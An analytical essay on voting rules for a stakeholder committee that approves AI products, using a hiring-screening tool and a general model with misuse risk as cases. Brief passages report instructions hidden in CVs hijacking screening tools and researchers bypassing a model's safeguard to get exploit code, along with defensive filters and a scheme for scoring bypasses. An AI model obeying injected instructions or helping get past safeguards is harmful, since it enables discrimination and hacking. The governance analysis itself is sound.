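The first test case is a tool that screens job applications. In tests it advances 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 22% from another, so the second group's rate is 73% of the first's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80% is initial evidence of discrimination, and the selection method then has to be justified as relevant to the job.

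The business members vote to approve the tool as it is, and the other eight vote against. The tool still reaches the market if applications pass by default unless ten members object. It also does if only votes cast count and enough opponents miss the meeting.

The tool appears to be worse than most current models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name-based bias in four models. But changing only the name cannot reveal bias that works through other details, such as where someone went to school.

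People can still dispute a measured gap, because the same gap in percentage points can pass or fail the four-fifths rule. A gap of 2.12 points easily passes if the tool advances half of the favoured group, because 47.88/50 is about 96%. It fails if the tool advances only a tenth, because 7.88/10 is about 79%. A developer who could choose whether to report points or ratios would have some control over how bad the result looked.

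The committee could therefore settle the pass mark before it sees the product. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests choosing such thresholds with median-based methods, which limit the influence of extreme proposals. Suppose the seven business members propose a minimum ratio of 80%, government 85%, experts 90% and civil society 95%. The median, which is the eighth-lowest of the fifteen proposals, is 85%. If the business members lowered their proposals to 50%, the median would stay at 85%, while the average would fall from 86% to 72%.

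This protection also depends on attendance. If the two civil society members and the expert are absent, seven of the twelve proposals come from business, so the median falls to 80%, or to 50% if the business members exaggerate. A member who will be away can easily send a number in advance.

With a pass mark of 85%, the committee could approve the tool on condition that it advanced at least 25.5% of the second group when it advanced 30% of the first. The condition would also have to cover how customers set the tool up. Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts and permissions. Clearly separating permissions, rules and CV text cut the success rate from about 65% to 1% for unauthorised requests from inside the employer, and from about 96% to below 6% for instructions hidden in CVs.

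A developer may not control those settings. Job applicants are suing the software company Workday for discrimination, and Workday has told the court that each customer turns on and configures its screening features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday is arguing in its own defense, but where customers do control the settings, approval of the developer's test version is weak evidence about a customer's version unless the customer has to keep the approved settings or repeat the test.

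### A general model with a disputed misuse risk

The second case is a capable general model that might help people hack computers. Outside researchers have found a way around one of its safeguards, and members disagree about whether this matters.

In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's latest models on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the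 filter also blocks more harmless requests.

In the invented case, some members vote differently from others in their group. "Limited release" means that for 60 days, only vetted customers can use the model while outside testers attack its safeguards. The votes for limited release show how many members choose it when the only alternative is refusal.

| Group | For unrestricted release | For limited release |
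|---|---|---|
| Developers (4) | 2 | 2 |
| Deploying businesses (3) | 3 | 3 |
| Experts (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Civil society (3) | 0 | 2 |
| Government (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Total (15) | 7 | 12 |

Unrestricted release gets seven votes, as many as the hiring tool, so it fails whether approval needs eight votes or ten. Its supporters then have good reason to accept limited release, which gets twelve votes and passes under either rule.

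If the model goes on sale unless ten members reject it, the result changes even though no member's opinion has changed, because only eight oppose unrestricted release. If adding conditions also takes ten votes, the seven who prefer no limits can block them and get unrestricted release. Conditional approval is therefore a weak safeguard when the default is unconditional approval, because the applicant's allies have nothing to gain by compromising.

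Refusal by default gives the other side some of the same advantage. With a threshold of ten, three of the twelve supporters of limited release could block it by holding out for a longer trial. That is less worrying if the demand comes from experts who want more tests than if it comes from a competitor's business partner who wants delay.

If approval requires a majority of every group, two developers who compete with the applicant can block limited release, even though twelve of the fifteen members support it. The proposal has a majority in four groups, but only two of the four developers vote for it. Giving stakeholder groups vetoes would carry the same danger. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting vetoes to predefined risks, such as surveillance of marginalised groups, and allowing appeals. A competitor could still claim to be worried about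 misuse, but would have to produce evidence.

Limited release could also be the default. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar idea for AI chips, which would revert to a restrictive set of rules if their current rules expired. In this committee, members who wanted unrestricted release and those who wanted refusal would both have a reason to keep talking. However, the model would need to stay on the developer's servers.

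The real release of GPT-5.6 followed a similar path, but with a single decider instead of a committee. The limited stage lasted less than two weeks before the government cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. Without a deadline, though, a deadlocked committee might leave a model in limited release indefinitely.

Members would also need to agree on how to judge the safeguards. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A committee that adopted it unchanged would let the industry decide how safeguards are judged.

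### Time limits and a fallback decider

An approval that expires makes the committee reconsider it, but also sets a new default. If renewal needs ten votes and the original approval had exactly ten, the product comes off the market if just one of those ten members switches sides. If approval continues unless ten members vote to end it, six can keep a product on sale even after strong evidence against it appears. Requiring eight votes for either renewal or withdrawal avoids both problems when all fifteen members vote.

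A date is also a poor trigger for reviewing the hiring tool. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, while GPT-4o-mini, released fourteen months later, had a racial gap of 0.61 points in the other direction. A developer could change the underlying model the day after approval, so the approval should lapse when the model changes, unless the new version passes the same test.

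A fallback decider becomes important if the committee needs ten votes to approve and ten to reject. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, point out that such rules remove the bias towards the default but often give no verdict. If each member is independently right 70% of the time, this committee reaches no verdict on 27% of applications.

A simple majority of the same members would get 83% of those undecided applications right, so the fallback decider improves on a majority vote only if it gets more than 83% of these difficult cases right. Real members' mistakes overlap, which would make the majority less accurate and easier to improve on. But if the fallback decider relies on the same test report from the developer, it may well repeat the committee's mistakes.

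An outside laboratory may be a better fallback for disputes about measurements. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes computer tests in which several parties voted on changes to a shared decision model. When a change needed two out of three votes, two parties passed one that harmed the third. When changes needed unanimous approval, a mistaken party vetoed a correct change in 32 of 200 random trials. Another rule let a veto stand only if a test laboratory re-measured the disputed cases. This rule resolved the conflicts and required the parties to disclose only 1 to 13 records.

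The same approach would suit the hiring tool. If experts and civil society blocked the tool over the 85% requirement, a laboratory could repeat the test, and their veto would stand only if the tool failed again. Retesting would help less with the general model. A laboratory can check whether a bypass works, but in the Fable 5 dispute Anthropic accepted that the technique worked and disputed how much it mattered.

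### Recusal of the applicant

If only the applicant's employee withdraws, fourteen members remain and a majority is still eight. If each group votes as a bloc, any three groups are still enough to win, and no fewer, so their relative power does not change. The applicant's competitors also remain. In the general-model case, they would be a majority of the three remaining developers and could still block approval under a rule requiring every group's consent.

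Removing all four developers leaves eleven members. Ten of them support limited release of the general model, and five support unrestricted release. The threshold then matters a great deal:

- If approval needs more than half of the eligible members, that means six votes. With bloc voting, any two of the three-seat groups can decide, and government has no power.
- If it needs two-thirds, that means eight votes. Any three of the four groups can decide, and all have equal power.
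- If it still needs ten votes, any two members can block it, whether or not anyone votes in blocs.

Limited release passes under all three rules, but under the fixed threshold of ten it gets exactly the ten votes it needs. Vermeule describes a similar problem in a US appeals court. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, five of the eight available judges voted to rehear the case before the full court, but the request failed because the rule required a majority of all ten. Setting the threshold as a share of eligible members avoids this problem, provided that members who merely stay away still count as eligible.

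Conflicts of interest are harder to handle when members are the applicant's customers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny, so all three deploying businesses on a committee could easily be customers of a large applicant. Excluding every customer might remove all three, including the people who know best how the tool works in practice. This is another reason to exclude only members with a stake in the particular application.

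A rule that requires a majority of every group must also specify what happens when a group has no eligible members, as when every developer has to withdraw. Dropping that group from the count would make sense, since otherwise no developer could get a model approved.
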